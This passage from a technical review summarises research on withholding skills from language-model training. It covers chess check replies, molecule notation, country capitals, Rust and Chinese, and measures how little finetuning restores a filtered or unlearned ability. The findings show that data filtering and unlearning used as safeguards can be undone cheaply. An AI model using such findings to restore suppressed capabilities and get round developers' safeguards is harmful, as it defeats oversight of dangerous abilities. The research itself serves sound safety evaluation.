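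The part of the skill that comes from everything else in the training data is what Marosi and Antal call corpus support, written *τ*. It is measured in units of what the skill's own examples add:

*τ* = odds(0) / (odds(1) − odds(0)).

In the example it is 1/19, or about 0.05. With this definition, thinning changes the log odds at a position by

ln((*f* + *τ*) / (1 + *τ*)).

Corpus support was about 0.15 early in training, at a background loss of 2.8 nats, and about 0.015 later on, at 1.85 nats. The formula gives these shifts in log odds for the two values:

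| Replies kept in the loss | Corpus support 0.15 | Corpus support 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| 10% | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| None | −2.0 | −4.2 |

The gap to the fully taught model widens during training, most of all for a model trained on none of the replies. If corpus support fell to zero, the shift would be ln *f*, where *f* is the fraction of replies kept. This is the constant shift that reweighting causes when the context doesn't reveal which kind of data comes next. For *f* = 0.1 it is −2.3, so a model trained on a tenth of the replies is already near its limit, while the shift for a model trained on none has no limit.

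Corpus support falls because the fully taught model improves faster than the never-taught model. Between 2.8 and 1.85 nats, the overall odds of a legal reply grew fivefold for the fully taught models and 1.5-fold for the never-taught models. In the derivation, a better network distinguishes positions more finely, so ordinary moves have less influence on what it does when in check. A network that perfectly distinguished check positions from ordinary ones would make no king-unsafe moves for any positive *f*, and the weight would stop mattering, as the theory predicts for networks with enough capacity. The chess models were still far from that point.

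At a given background loss, corpus support showed no trend with model size. But larger models usually reach a lower background loss, so the gap should be wider for them in practice. Marosi and Antal offer this as the reason Rathi and Radford saw filtering become more effective with scale.

### Why the overall score moves less

The formula describes a single position, while competence is an average over thousands. The average understates the shift in log odds, because the probability of a legal move barely changes in positions where the model is almost certain to make one. Suppose a model scores 0.98 on half of the positions and 0.50 on the other half, for an average of 0.74. Lowering the log odds by 1 in every position reduces the two scores to 0.95 and 0.27, and the average to 0.61. The log odds of the average fall by only 0.6.

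For small shifts, the overall log odds move by the shift at each position times

1 − Var(*q*ₓ) / (*q̄*(1 − *q̄*)),

where *q*ₓ is the competence at one position and *q̄* is the average. The more uneven the model is across positions, the smaller this factor becomes. In the chess models it was roughly 0.6. It also explains how a threefold change in the ratio between the overall odds can go with a tenfold fall in corpus support.

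With averaging taken into account, the relation fits chess very well. Marosi and Antal estimated corpus support from only the never-taught and fully taught models, not the thinned ones. At 9.7 million parameters and *f* = 0.1, the mean predicted shift in the overall score was −1.03 log odds, and the measured shift was −1.07. The root-mean-square error was 0.039 log odds over 15 thinned models of this size, and 0.089 for four 64-million-parameter models whose training data kept as little as 1% of the replies. Using ln *f* alone gave errors of 0.92 and 1.59, respectively.

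The relation also held for 7-billion-parameter models trained on web text that kept 30% of the targets stating a country's capital. Its error was 0.14 log odds, less than half the difference between two runs with different random seeds.

In the derivation, each position has its own corpus support, but the good fit in chess comes from using one common value for all positions. When Marosi and Antal used each position's own odds instead, the errors rose to 0.20 and 0.32 log odds. The increase may only be noise, because this method requires estimating thousands of separate odds from single models. Still, the results support the formula more strongly than they support the weighted-frequency explanation behind it.

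### Other skills and larger models

Outside chess and capitals, the relation mostly fails unless its numbers are fitted. Marosi and Antal tested it on six other skills in 9.7-million-parameter models. The errors ranged from 0.26 log odds, for making a verb agree with its subject in web text, to 1.7, for closing brackets in an artificial language of nested brackets. The error was 0.80 for closing a ring in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, and 0.71 for passing in the board game Othello when a player has no legal move. When they fitted corpus support and the averaging factor to the thinned models at each background loss, the errors for all six skills fell to between 0.10 and 0.42. The general shape of the relation therefore carries over, but two reference models are not enough to predict the gap.

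In three skills that never-taught models lacked entirely, thinning did more harm than the relation predicted, by 0.24 to 0.50 log odds. For example, where a ring should close, a never-taught model gave 74% of its probability to another atom and 0.04% to the correct closing digit. The derivation assumes that thinning leaves the network's representations unchanged and alters only the frequencies it reads off them. If the network can learn the necessary features only from the skill's own examples, removing most of those examples should also slow that learning and make the gap larger than predicted. That would account for these three skills, though Marosi and Antal didn't test the explanation. It can't explain all the misses, because the largest was for closing brackets, where never-taught models did have some competence.

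Predicting large models from small ones worked better. Marosi and Antal fitted the relation to thinned models of some sizes, then added the fitted shift to the fully taught curve of a larger model. In chess, they held out groups of runs with the smallest fractions, certain model sizes, and a different learning-rate schedule. The median errors on these groups were 0.026 to 0.040 log odds. A fit to models of up to 431 million parameters also predicted models with 1.28 and 3.0 billion, but this was tested on only one thinned model at each of the two larger sizes, at a fraction (10%) that the fit had covered.

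On web text, fits to models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters predicted the delays of six skills at 7 billion parameters with a mean error of 0.058 nats. A developer could therefore use small models to estimate how long a filter will delay an ability. But the method requires the larger model's fully taught curve, so it predicts the gap between two models and not the filtered model's ability by itself.

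### What never-taught models do in check

A low score could mean that the model learned nothing about answering check, or that it learned something useful that doesn't show in its moves. To distinguish these, Marosi and Antal classified every possible output at 8,313 held-out positions in check. A 64-million-parameter model whose training loss had never included a reply to check put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check. The fully taught model put 2% there. The untaught model's share stayed between 46% and 50% at every background loss below 2.2 nats, so general improvement did not reduce it.

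Among the legal replies, though, the never-taught model usually ranked the player's move highest. It did so on 64% of boards with at least two legal replies, compared with 68% for the fully taught model. Picking at random would give 30%.

This model still had many replies to check in its training context, whereas the models trained only on games without a check had none. Such games make up 9% of the total and average 43 moves, compared with 70 for the others. Marosi and Antal gave these models held-out games up to the first check. The models ranked the played move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, almost as often as fully taught models. Always choosing the legal reply that is most common in the training games would have matched the played move in about 41%.

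A model could score well on this test without any notion of check, just by knowing which moves are generally sensible, because the test compares only legal replies. Marosi and Antal therefore built pairs of boards on which the same piece stands on the same square and can make the same two moves. Only the first move ends the check on one board, and only the second ends it on the other. Neither move captures anything or gives check, so neither stands out for another reason. A model that always prefers one of the moves gets one board right and the other wrong, which scores zero for the pair. Guessing separately on each board would get both right a quarter of the time.

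| Parameters | Played move ranked first, trained without checks | Same, fully taught | Legal move preferred on both boards, trained without checks | Same, fully taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | 65% | 68% | 65% | 93% |
| 24 million | 66% | 71% | 70% | 96% |
| 64 million | 67% | 71% | 75% | 97% |
| 163 million | 68% | 70% | 78% | 97% |

So the models had learned something about the safety of the king from games in which nobody attacked it, and the larger models had learned more. Many of the 18,701 pairs share a game. When Marosi and Antal used each game in only one pair, the scores fell somewhat, to 57–72%. They trained one such model per size. These models were trained on about three times as many tokens as the fully taught models they were compared with, because Marosi and Antal matched the models on loss rather than on the amount of text.

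This knowledge probably comes from the rule against exposing one's own king, which also applies in games without a check. For example, a player whose bishop shields the king from an enemy rook may not move the bishop away. Marosi and Antal tested this by also removing the loss on positions outside check where some otherwise legal move would expose the king. Corpus support fell by 63%, compared with only 33% and 19% when they removed random groups that made up 29% and 16% of positions. A filter that catches every example of an ability can therefore leave much of the ability in place, because closely related examples also teach it.

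The models trained without checks could often tell which move was safe, but they had not learned to put the king's safety first when in check. At a first check, they put only 45–52% of their probability on legal replies, compared with 85–91% for fully taught models. When the loss includes replies to check again, the models learn this priority first.

A chess model can stay much closer to the rules when its training lacks only unusual positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter model to choose the best move for a given board. From 528 million boards, they had removed about 2.5 million of two types. In the first, a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three white queens. In the second, one side had two bishops on squares of the same colour. The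 model's moves were legal 97% of the time on the first type, 98% on the second, and 90% on invented boards with up to 15 white knights. But unlike the models of Marosi and Antal, which had never had to escape check in training, this model had seen every piece move and had answered many checks, so it only had to apply familiar rules to unfamiliar boards.

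## Giving the withheld examples back: chess, molecules, capitals and a programming language

The chess models trained without replies to check could often distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones, but they didn't prioritize safety. Marosi and Antal then measured how much data it takes to correct this. They took saved checkpoints of never-taught models, put the replies to check back into the loss, and continued training on games the models had not yet seen. In the main runs they restored every reply, so replies to check again made up about 7% of the targets. This is finetuning on the original distribution in the strict sense.

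Relearning is measured by the tokens it takes, as a share of the tokens needed to reach the same level from initialization. For chess, that level is a probability of 0.6 on legal moves, which is low compared with the 0.85–0.91 that fully taught models reach at the first check of a game.

The comparison with an untrained model of the same size goes back to *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, in which Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) finetuned text-trained models on Python code. In their example, a model with 40 million parameters finetuned on 300,000 characters of Python did as well as an untrained one given roughly a thousand times as much. This multiplier shrank as the finetuning data grew, by a factor of about 6.6 for each tenfold increase according to their fitted formula. The data saved compared with an untrained model therefore depends on the target performance, and a low target makes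 relearning look easier.

### Relearning to escape check

When the replies returned, the never-taught chess models had a competence of 0.32–0.50. From the checkpoint with the lowest background loss in each run, they reached the required level in at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens needed from initialization. In a separate set of runs with the same settings, Marosi and Antal returned the replies at three points in the training of each model:

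| Parameters | Tokens read before the return | Tokens to relearn | Share of the tokens needed from initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | 77 million | 28 million | 24% |
| 9.7 million | 145 million | 12 million | 11% |
| 9.7 million | 619 million | 0.9 million | 0.8% |
| 64 million | 97 million | 12 million | 11% |
| 64 million | 193 million | 1.0 million | 0.9% |
| 64 million | 644 million | 0.3 million | 0.2% |

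Models that had trained longer on everything else needed far fewer examples to relearn the skill. At its last checkpoint, the larger model needed about 20,000 examples of replies to check in chess, while an untrained model of the same size needs nearly 8 million to reach the same level. This only helps someone who already has the trained model, because its 644 million tokens of earlier training are about six times what an untrained model needs to learn the skill.

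The shares from the late checkpoints are upper estimates because the models relearned in two to seven optimizer steps of 131,072 tokens each. With batches a quarter of that size, the larger model needed only about 110,000 tokens, or about 8,000 replies to check in chess.

The higher figures, 3.1–7.5%, also include the 50 steps used to rebuild the optimizer's running averages, which the saved checkpoints lacked. In the first 20 of these steps the weights didn't change, and in the next 30 the learning rate rose gradually while the model trained on everything except moves that reply to check.

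The lower figures answer the question better. The higher ones mostly reflect the length of the 50-step optimizer warm-up, which contains none of the missing examples and always covers about 6.6 million tokens, however much the model has left to learn. A developer who kept the optimizer's state could skip the warm-up. Someone who has only the weights does need it, but can run it on data that already include the missing examples, as Marosi and Antal did in another set of chess runs. Still, anyone quoting a figure of a few tenths of a percent should say that it leaves out the warm-up.

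After the withheld replies to check were returned to the training data, the last checkpoint of the 64-million-parameter model took only eight steps to cut the probability it gave to moves that ignore the check from 0.48 to 0.14. Most of the difference went to legal king moves, which rose from 0.20 to 0.47. But the model did not get better at choosing among the legal replies. Its most probable legal reply matched the player's move on 62–64% of boards throughout the first 16 steps. The model had already learned to choose among legal replies from the rest of the data, and the returned examples mainly taught it when to apply that ability.

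Finetuning on one kind of check did not restore every kind of reply, however. Marosi and Antal took the 9.7-million-parameter model trained only on games without a check and finetuned it on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight. A knight's check can't be blocked, so the player has to move the king or capture the knight. The probability the model assigned to legal replies rose from 0.57 to 0.90 on new knight checks. On boards where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell from 0.39 to 0.35, and finetuning on ordinary moves lowered it just as much. Finetuning on the same number of forced blocks instead raised it to 0.89 on those boards. Each set of examples had only one run, and there were only 92 test boards for blocking, but the results suggest that hand-picked finetuning data can fail to restore part of an ability. The original distribution avoids this problem because it contains every kind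 of reply.

Recovery began even faster with molecules. In SMILES strings, the same digit marks the two atoms where a ring closes, as in C1CCCCC1 for cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms. A model trained without the closing digits gave the correct one an average probability of 0.0004. This rose to 0.04 after one step with the digits back in the loss, 0.36 after two steps, and 0.60 after twelve. Each step contained roughly 1,700 closing digits. The early jump looks much like the correction of a constant shift, but such a correction wouldn't be enough for the model to choose the right digit when several rings were open.

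### A scrambled rule as a control

A trained chess model might relearn quickly only because it already has useful features for representing the board, in which case it might learn any new rule about check positions just as fast. To test this, Marosi and Antal made a control rule by scrambling the move labels. They used a fixed table that maps every move to a different one, and replaced each reply to check with the move it maps to. If the table maps "king to g1" to "rook a3 to a6", the target becomes the rook move whenever the player moved the king to g1, even if there is no rook on the board.

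The scrambled rule is exactly as predictable as the true one, because anyone who can predict the player's reply can look up its partner. Untrained models needed about the same number of tokens for both rules (within a factor of 1.06). But never-taught models starting from the same checkpoints needed 2.4–16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the true one.

This shows that general training explains only part of the reduction in tokens. The scrambled rule serves the same purpose as Ebbinghaus's similar new poem. The 9.7-million-parameter model at its last checkpoint learned the scrambled rule in about 12 million tokens, roughly a tenth of what an untrained model needs. It learned the true rule in less than a million, a further reduction by a factor of almost 13. At the earliest checkpoint in the same set of runs, the true rule took only 1.6 times fewer tokens than the scrambled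 one. The model therefore acquired most of its head start in escaping check while it trained on other positions.

The control probably overstates that head start somewhat. The scrambled targets are usually moves that no piece on the board can make, and a trained chess model gives such moves very little probability. It has to unlearn those low probabilities to learn the targets, which an untrained model doesn't have to do. Some of the extra tokens may therefore reflect this unlearning rather than knowledge of the true rule.

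### Predicting the cost from general progress

How much training a never-taught model needs to reach the required level depends on its progress elsewhere, but the same progress matters more for some skills than for others. Marosi and Antal therefore use a measure they call logit distance, which is the log odds of the required level minus the log odds of a comparison model's score. When all the targets return, the comparison model is a fully taught model with the same size and background loss as the never-taught model. When only a fraction of the targets return, it is a model trained on that fraction from the start.

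A negative distance means that the comparison model already exceeds the required level, and Marosi and Antal call the excess a surplus. If the required level is 0.6, a fully taught model that scores 0.6 has no surplus, one that scores 0.8 has a surplus of about one unit, and one that scores 0.92 has about two. The never-taught model scores far lower in each case. The surplus describes how well the never-taught model would do if its training had included the missing examples.

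For chess, the fitted cost as a share of the tokens needed from initialization is

cost = 0.30 × 10^(−1.12*s*),

where *s* is the surplus. A model whose background loss has only just fallen far enough needs about 30% of the tokens that an untrained model needs. Each further unit of surplus lowers this by 1.12 powers of ten, or a factor of about 13. The paper fitted separate numbers for verb agreement in web text (choosing between "is" and "are", for example) and for closing rings in SMILES:

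| Skill | No surplus | One unit | Two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaping check | 30% | 2.3% | 0.17% |
| Verb agreement | 24% | 3.0% | 0.36% |
| Closing a ring | 38% | 10% | 2.5% |

The amount of finetuning needed to restore ring closure falls only about fourfold per unit of surplus, so at a surplus of two it is about fifteen times the amount needed for chess. Marosi and Antal found that the rates differ by more than chance would explain, but they don't give a reason. A developer can't assume the chess rate holds for another ability.

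The fit covers 312 returns from only 27 training runs, because each run supplied many checkpoints. Individual chess results typically differ from the fitted line by a factor of up to about 1.8. The chess rate also ranged from 0.78 to 1.20 powers of ten per unit, depending on the required level. The broad pattern is therefore much more certain than any single percentage.

Relearning is also slow if the targets return before the background loss has fallen far enough, but here the delay comes from the training needed to lower that loss. The model reaches the required level at about the same background loss as a model that had the targets all along, with a median difference of at most 0.04 nats, so starting late sets it back very little.

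Othello doesn't fit the relation. Models that had never been taught the forced pass learned it within about eight optimizer steps, even when their background loss was still somewhat too high. One model that started much earlier in training failed to learn it in 306 steps. In 46 of the 53 Othello returns, the models learned the pass within five steps, which is too fast to measure a rate.

A model's test score when the withheld examples were given back was almost useless for predicting how many tokens it would need to recover the ability. Marosi and Antal looked at 207 cases in which the model still scored near the bottom of the scale, and checked how often various measures correctly ranked two models by the tokens needed. Logit distance ranked 85% of pairs correctly, background loss 77%, and the test score 53%, where guessing would get 50%. The test score was bound to do poorly here, because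 they had chosen models with similar scores. But a developer whose filter has worked is in the same situation, and can't tell from a low score whether the model is a hundred tokens or a hundred million tokens from recovering the suppressed ability.

*No Second Run* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about base models in general. It measures how a model's score rises as the model is finetuned on more data in one subject, and finds that a model that starts with a lower score can overtake one that starts higher.

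Logit distance requires a fully taught model for comparison, and a developer who filters a large training run will not usually have trained a second model on the unfiltered data. Background loss is much easier to obtain and ranked the models nearly as well.

More pretraining doesn't improve every kind of finetuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extending pretraining can make a model worse after it is finetuned to follow instructions or handle images, because its weights become more sensitive to later changes. Hernandez and colleagues likewise found that small models trained on text and then on a lot of Python never caught up with models trained on Python alone. These results concern a model's final quality, while Marosi and Antal measured how much data a model needs to reach a fixed and fairly modest level. A model could well reach that level with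 less data and still end up slightly worse.

### How little of the network has to change

If relearning mostly connects parts that the network already has, a small change to the weights should be enough. Marosi and Antal tested this in chess models by returning the replies to check to the training data and training only one layer, or only small added matrices called low-rank adapters. With one layer in the upper half of the network, or with adapters of rank 4 or 16, the models needed 1.3–7.4 times as many tokens to reach the target level as when every weight could change. That is still a small fraction of the tokens needed from initialization. Training only the first layer took 39–50 times as many tokens at 64 million parameters, and the smaller models never reached the target level within their training budget.

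They also transplanted the change in weights caused by the returned replies. They computed it at one checkpoint, subtracted the change from the same number of ordinary training steps, and added the difference to other checkpoints of the same run without further training. In 64-million-parameter models, a change computed after 226 million tokens was 1.5% of the size of the weights. It raised the probability on legal replies to 0.58–0.65 at every later checkpoint, up to 1.93 billion tokens. The corresponding change for the scrambled rule gave a probability of 0.62 at its own checkpoint, but only 0.37 at the next and 0.07 at the last.

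So the true rule relies on something in the network that stays in place as training continues. Each network has its own version of it, since the change did nothing for a model trained from a different random initialization. It is less clear what it consists of. Marosi and Antal found directions in the model's activity through which attacked squares influence king moves, and removed them before returning the replies. Relearning then took only 2.9% more tokens than it did after they removed random directions. Either the model had other ways to use information about attacked squares, or these directions weren't what made relearning fast.

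### Capitals in a model with 7 billion parameters

Chess models are small, and escaping check is a skill with clear rules. To test factual knowledge, Marosi and Antal trained 7-billion-parameter models on web text and excluded each capital's name from the loss wherever it appeared within 128 tokens after its country's name. They later restored these targets to the loss at six checkpoints in each of two training runs. The threshold for recovery was a probability of 0.20 on the correct capital. Models trained without this exclusion took about 1.65 billion tokens to reach that threshold and ended training at 0.33 and 0.39.

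| Tokens read before the return | Cost in the first run | Cost in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| 3.36 billion | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 2.15 billion | 11% | 12% |
| 1.52 billion | 15% | 22% |
| 1.07 billion or less | Not reached (over 35%) | Not reached (over 36%) |

Percentages are again shares of the tokens needed from initialization. At the last checkpoint, the models needed 18 million and 30 million tokens of ordinary web text. The shares at all three later checkpoints were within a factor of four of the predictions from the relation fitted to much smaller models. These shares are somewhat noisy. If the model has to stay above the level for three evaluations in a row, the 15% becomes 23%.

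A scrambled version, in which each country gets another country's capital, took 12 times as many tokens to learn as the true version when training started from the last checkpoint, and 1.3 times as many when it started from initialization. So the models had already learned a good deal about which capital belongs to which country. They could have learned it from the capitals that stayed in the text as context, and from training on naming the country that a city belongs to. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a fact that a developer has removed from the text altogether, such as the birthplace of an invented person.

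How early in training a skill normally develops also matters. At the same six checkpoints, Marosi and Antal restored the training targets for verb agreement, which a fully taught model of this size masters after less than 80 million tokens. The skill came back every time, after 2.7–5.6% of the tokens needed to learn it from initialization. Even the earliest checkpoint, which was too early for capitals, was well past the point at which a model can learn agreement.

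### Rust, astronomy and Chinese

The experiment closest to the situation developers face removes whole documents on some subject from a model's training text, then trains the model on the unfiltered text. Marosi and Antal did this for astronomy, the programming language Rust and Chinese, which make up 0.53%, 0.22% and 0.15% of their web text. They trained twelve models of 20 to 300 million parameters after removing every document they had labelled as belonging to one of the three subjects, then continued training each model on the unfiltered text for 300 steps, or about 79 million tokens.

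A model's score is how often its most probable next token was correct at places in new documents where the answer requires knowledge of the subject. The filtered models scored lower but still got some of these tokens right. At 300 million parameters, the model trained without Rust got 45% right, compared with 70% for the unfiltered model. The table shows how many finetuning tokens it took to close half of the gap, as a share of the tokens on that subject that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from initialization.

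| Subject removed | 20 million parameters | 60 million | 150 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3.8% | 7.5% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Rust | 4.7% | 5.1% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Chinese | 3.0% | 6.1% | 6.1% | Over 5.9% |

Eleven of the twelve models thus closed half of the gap with a few percent of the usual data. Only one, the smallest model without Chinese, closed three quarters of its gap within the 300 steps, using 8.3% of the usual data. The others had closed 42–67% when the runs ended. Each figure comes from a single run, and the runs were too short to show how much data full recovery would take.

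A much longer experiment, which returned Rust to a 7-billion-parameter model, does show it. The model had been trained on 3.9 billion tokens of web text from which a filter had removed all but about 3% of the Rust. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for a matching model trained on unfiltered text. Marosi and Antal then continued training both models on the same 500 million tokens of unfiltered text. They kept the optimizer's state, so there was no warm-up to count or leave out.

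| Part of the gap closed | Tokens after the return | Tokens from initialization | Share | Share of Rust tokens, counting those the filter missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.4 million | 450 million | 2.1% | 28% |
| Three quarters | 40 million | 1.2 billion | 3.4% | 13% |
| Nine tenths | 341 million | 2.6 billion | 13% | 18% |

Going from three quarters of the gap closed to nine tenths took over seven times as many tokens as closing the first three quarters. "A few percent" therefore describes how long the model takes to recover most of its vocabulary of Rust terms, and full recovery takes considerably longer.

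Leaks in the filter also make a large difference here. The model had already read about 259,000 tokens of Rust before the withheld examples were returned, and it needed only about 21,000 more to close half of the gap. Counting all the Rust it had ever read, it needed 28% as much as the unfiltered model to reach the same accuracy, rather than 2.1%. The 2.1% figure is still right for estimating how much more training the filtered model needs, while the 28% figure is better for estimating how much Rust a model must read in total. In chess, 9.7-million-parameter models that had kept 3% of the replies to check relearned with a quarter of the training that never-taught models needed. A perfect Rust filter might have increased the retraining needed by a similar factor, although nobody has tested this at 7 billion parameters.

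Predicting terms isn't the same as programming, so Marosi and Antal also had both models write Rust. They gave each model 212 function-writing tasks, sampled ten answers per task, and counted how many compiled, meaning that the Rust compiler accepted them as valid programs. When the unfiltered text returned, 18% of the filtered model's answers compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. This is how the filtered model's score developed:

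| Tokens after the return | Answers that compiled |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18% |
| 7.9 million | 20% |
| 15.7 million | 20% |
| 31.5 million | 16% |
| 62.9 million | 17% |
| 126 million | 20% |
| 252 million | 29% |
| 500 million | 37% |

Compiling showed no clear improvement over the first 126 million tokens, although by then the model had closed more than three quarters of the gap in predicting terms. Closing half of the gap took more than 25 times as many tokens for compiling as for predicting terms. After 500 million tokens, equal to 13% of its earlier training, the model's compiling result was close to that of the unfiltered model, which had fallen to 41%, and the difference was within the margin of error.

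Fewer answers did what the task required. The share passing the tests rose from 3.8% to 6.3% for the filtered model and from 7.3% to 7.6% for the unfiltered model. Because both models scored so low, these results provide little evidence about how fast real programming skill returns.

The compile test is the best evidence in the paper against a simple "yes" to the question. Rust appears to return almost at once when measured on single tokens, but none of the model's code compiled during the first hundred million tokens of finetuning. A function compiles only if every part of it is valid, so the model must get many tokens right in a row, and small gains on each token may not affect the compile rate for a long time. Writing valid code may also depend on parts of the language that take more examples to learn than its characteristic terms do. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.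 The paper also doesn't give the number of tokens an untrained model needs to reach the same compile rate, so there is no from-scratch figure to compare with the 2.1%.

### Never-taught and once-taught models compared

All of these models lacked the ability from the start, or nearly so. Marosi and Antal also compared never-taught chess models with once-taught models of the same size and background loss, which had learned to escape check and then lost the skill. They removed the skill in four ways. Two groups of models continued training without replies to check, one for 8 million tokens and the other for 64 million. For a third group, they used gradient ascent on those replies, and for a fourth, an unlearning method that scrambles the representation of check positions.

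To make the comparison fair, the token count for the never-taught model began only once it had reached the once-taught model's starting score. Even so, the never-taught model needed 5–20 times as many tokens to get from that score to the required level. This range covers only 26 of the 52 once-taught models. The other 26 were already at the required level when the withheld replies were given back, so they had nothing to relearn.

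Some of these models had recovered with no replies to check in the loss. In models unlearned by gradient ascent, ordinary training on other positions brought competence back to 0.81–0.91 within 12 steps. The same training changed the never-taught models' competence by less than 0.03. When only a tenth of the replies to check were returned, 51 of the 52 once-taught models reached the level, including the 26 that started there, but only 5 of the 13 never-taught models did so within their training budget.

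In SMILES, never-taught models needed 4–11 times as many tokens to learn to close rings as once-taught models needed to relearn it. The once-taught models took only one to three optimizer steps, so each ratio could be off by a factor of about 1.5. The skill did not return by itself here. Models made to unlearn it by scrambling their representations got slightly worse when they continued training without the closing digits.

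The pattern did not hold on web text. In models with 300 million parameters, never-taught models needed 0.8–2.7 times as many tokens to learn verb agreement as once-taught models needed to relearn it, so in some cases the never-taught models were faster. Marosi and Antal point out that the removal had been incomplete. The never-taught models chose between the two verb forms at chance, scoring 0.50–0.51, while the once-taught models still scored 0.65–0.74 after continued training without agreement targets and 0.61–0.70 after gradient ascent. Marosi and Antal argue that the advantage of having once learned a skill depends on how far the removal has lowered performance on that skill.

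That explanation fits the three domains, but there are only seven comparisons for web text, and another explanation is at least as plausible. The never-taught models learned agreement with just 1.8–2.6% of the tokens that a fully taught model had needed. When general knowledge of the language makes a skill this easy to learn, having learned it before can't reduce the number of tokens needed much further.

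Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, removed the difference in starting scores more thoroughly. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two gave almost identical predictions. They then trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, and the originally bilingual model learned it much faster.

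Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the English-only model. Its predictions matched too, but it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The model that relearned Korean quickly had shown no trace of it in its outputs, so its advantage must have come from what remained in its weights. The same thing happened with models that had once learned multiplication and division.

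## Models taught everything first, then trained on narrowed data

The Korean experiment shows that part of an ability can survive in the weights after the outputs have changed completely. How fast a model relearns the ability depends on how much of it survives. That depends on the number of training steps on the narrowed data, the learning rate, and anything else that acted on the weights during that training.

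### Counting letters, and stories without twists

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, tested this on small language models of about 3 million parameters. They pretrained the models on strings of the letters a, b and c, each with an instruction, such as to count the a's among the last 40 letters. They then finetuned the models for 10,000 steps on counting only b's, and finally finetuned them on counting a's again, which they called reverse finetuning.

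In some runs, the middle-stage strings always contained exactly one more b than a. A model can find the number of b's in these strings by counting the a's, as before, and adding one. Jain and colleagues call this small addition a wrapper. In models finetuned at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons improved their counting of a's again.

Recovery was faster if the other task, counting b's, had been common in pretraining. When b's made up 10% or 30% of the counting questions, the models counted a's well again after 100 to 1,000 steps. This took about 3,000 steps when b's made up only 0.1%, and 4,500 for a comparison model that had learned to count b's but never a's. Jain and colleagues explain that finetuning does little damage to the counting of a's if the model can already count b's, because it only has to use that ability more. A model that has barely learned to count b's has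 to convert its ability to count a's into the new one. Training on narrowed data is usually like the first case, because the data contain only things the model already handles.

The models that had once been taught the ability recovered it even at a low learning rate, at which the comparison model failed to reach perfect accuracy. Small steps can't move the weights far, so most of what the models needed must still have been in place. But a high learning rate during the narrowing could destroy the ability. Jain and colleagues also studied networks whose weights they had generated directly from a short program for counting a's. Reverse finetuning brought the ability back after finetuning on b's at a rate of 0.01, even when the reverse rate was a hundred times lower, but not after finetuning at 0.1.

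A test with children's stories included a never-taught model. Jain and colleagues pretrained models of 91 million parameters to write stories with requested features, such as a twist, and then finetuned them to stop writing twists. The most thorough method removed all stories with twists and attached the request for a twist to stories without one. In models treated this way, 12% of the stories written on request had a twist, the same as in a model pretrained without any such stories. All the models then trained only on stories with twists:

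| Finetuning steps | Once taught, at two learning rates | Never taught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% and 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% and 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% and 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% and 81% | 81% |

The scores are noisy, and another language model judged which stories had a twist. Still, the previously taught models had a clear lead after 300 steps, which had disappeared by step 3,000.

### Forgetting that further training reverses

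After longer training on narrowed data, finetuning on data like the original may no longer restore what a model lost. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama 2 models on instructions for up to ten passes over the data. They then trained copies from different stages on web text similar to the pretraining data, using as many tokens as one pass over the instructions. When the 7-billion-parameter model had made no more than four passes over the instructions, this retraining returned its general knowledge scores to their original level or above. Zhang and colleagues call this recoverable drop pseudo forgetting. After more than four passes, the scores stayed below their original level even though the retrained model predicted web text as well as it had at first. They call this lasting loss actual forgetting, and in the 13-billion-parameter model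 it began after two passes.

A sharp fall in test scores can be entirely reversible. In a controlled experiment from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one, although the knowledge was still recoverable.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found out what happens inside the model during such a collapse. They taught a language model facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, whose details, such as hometown and employer, came from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose details all came from group B's lists. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly returned without any further training on group A while the model was still learning the new people, and then slowly declined.

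During the collapse, the model's logits for all the facts about group A moved in the same direction, towards the other list of answers. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this average change, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. The average change resembles the constant shift that reweighting can produce, and is just as easy to undo. The slow decline came from changes specific to each fact, so no single correction can reverse it.

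Palit and colleagues found the same two parts in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model pretrained on real text. After finetuning it on new facts, they removed a single direction from the change in each weight matrix, which restored most of the old facts. Old facts also began to return without this step as training continued when the new facts were about invented people, but never when they were about real products and their makers. They suggest that the shift kept helping the model in the second case because the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer.

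### A grammar with half of its rules removed

In these experiments, the middle stage of training also taught the models something new. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied narrowing by itself in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language whose rules they knew completely.

Each sequence in this language starts from a hidden symbol, the root, which can be any of 24 symbols. A rule replaces the root with a pair of symbols, and further rules replace each of those with another pair. After four rounds there are 16 symbols, which are the tokens the model is trained on. At every level, each symbol has six alternative rules, and the six pairs they produce work like synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the hidden symbols from the tokens. Level 1 contains the rules that produce the tokens, and level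 4 contains the rules for the root.

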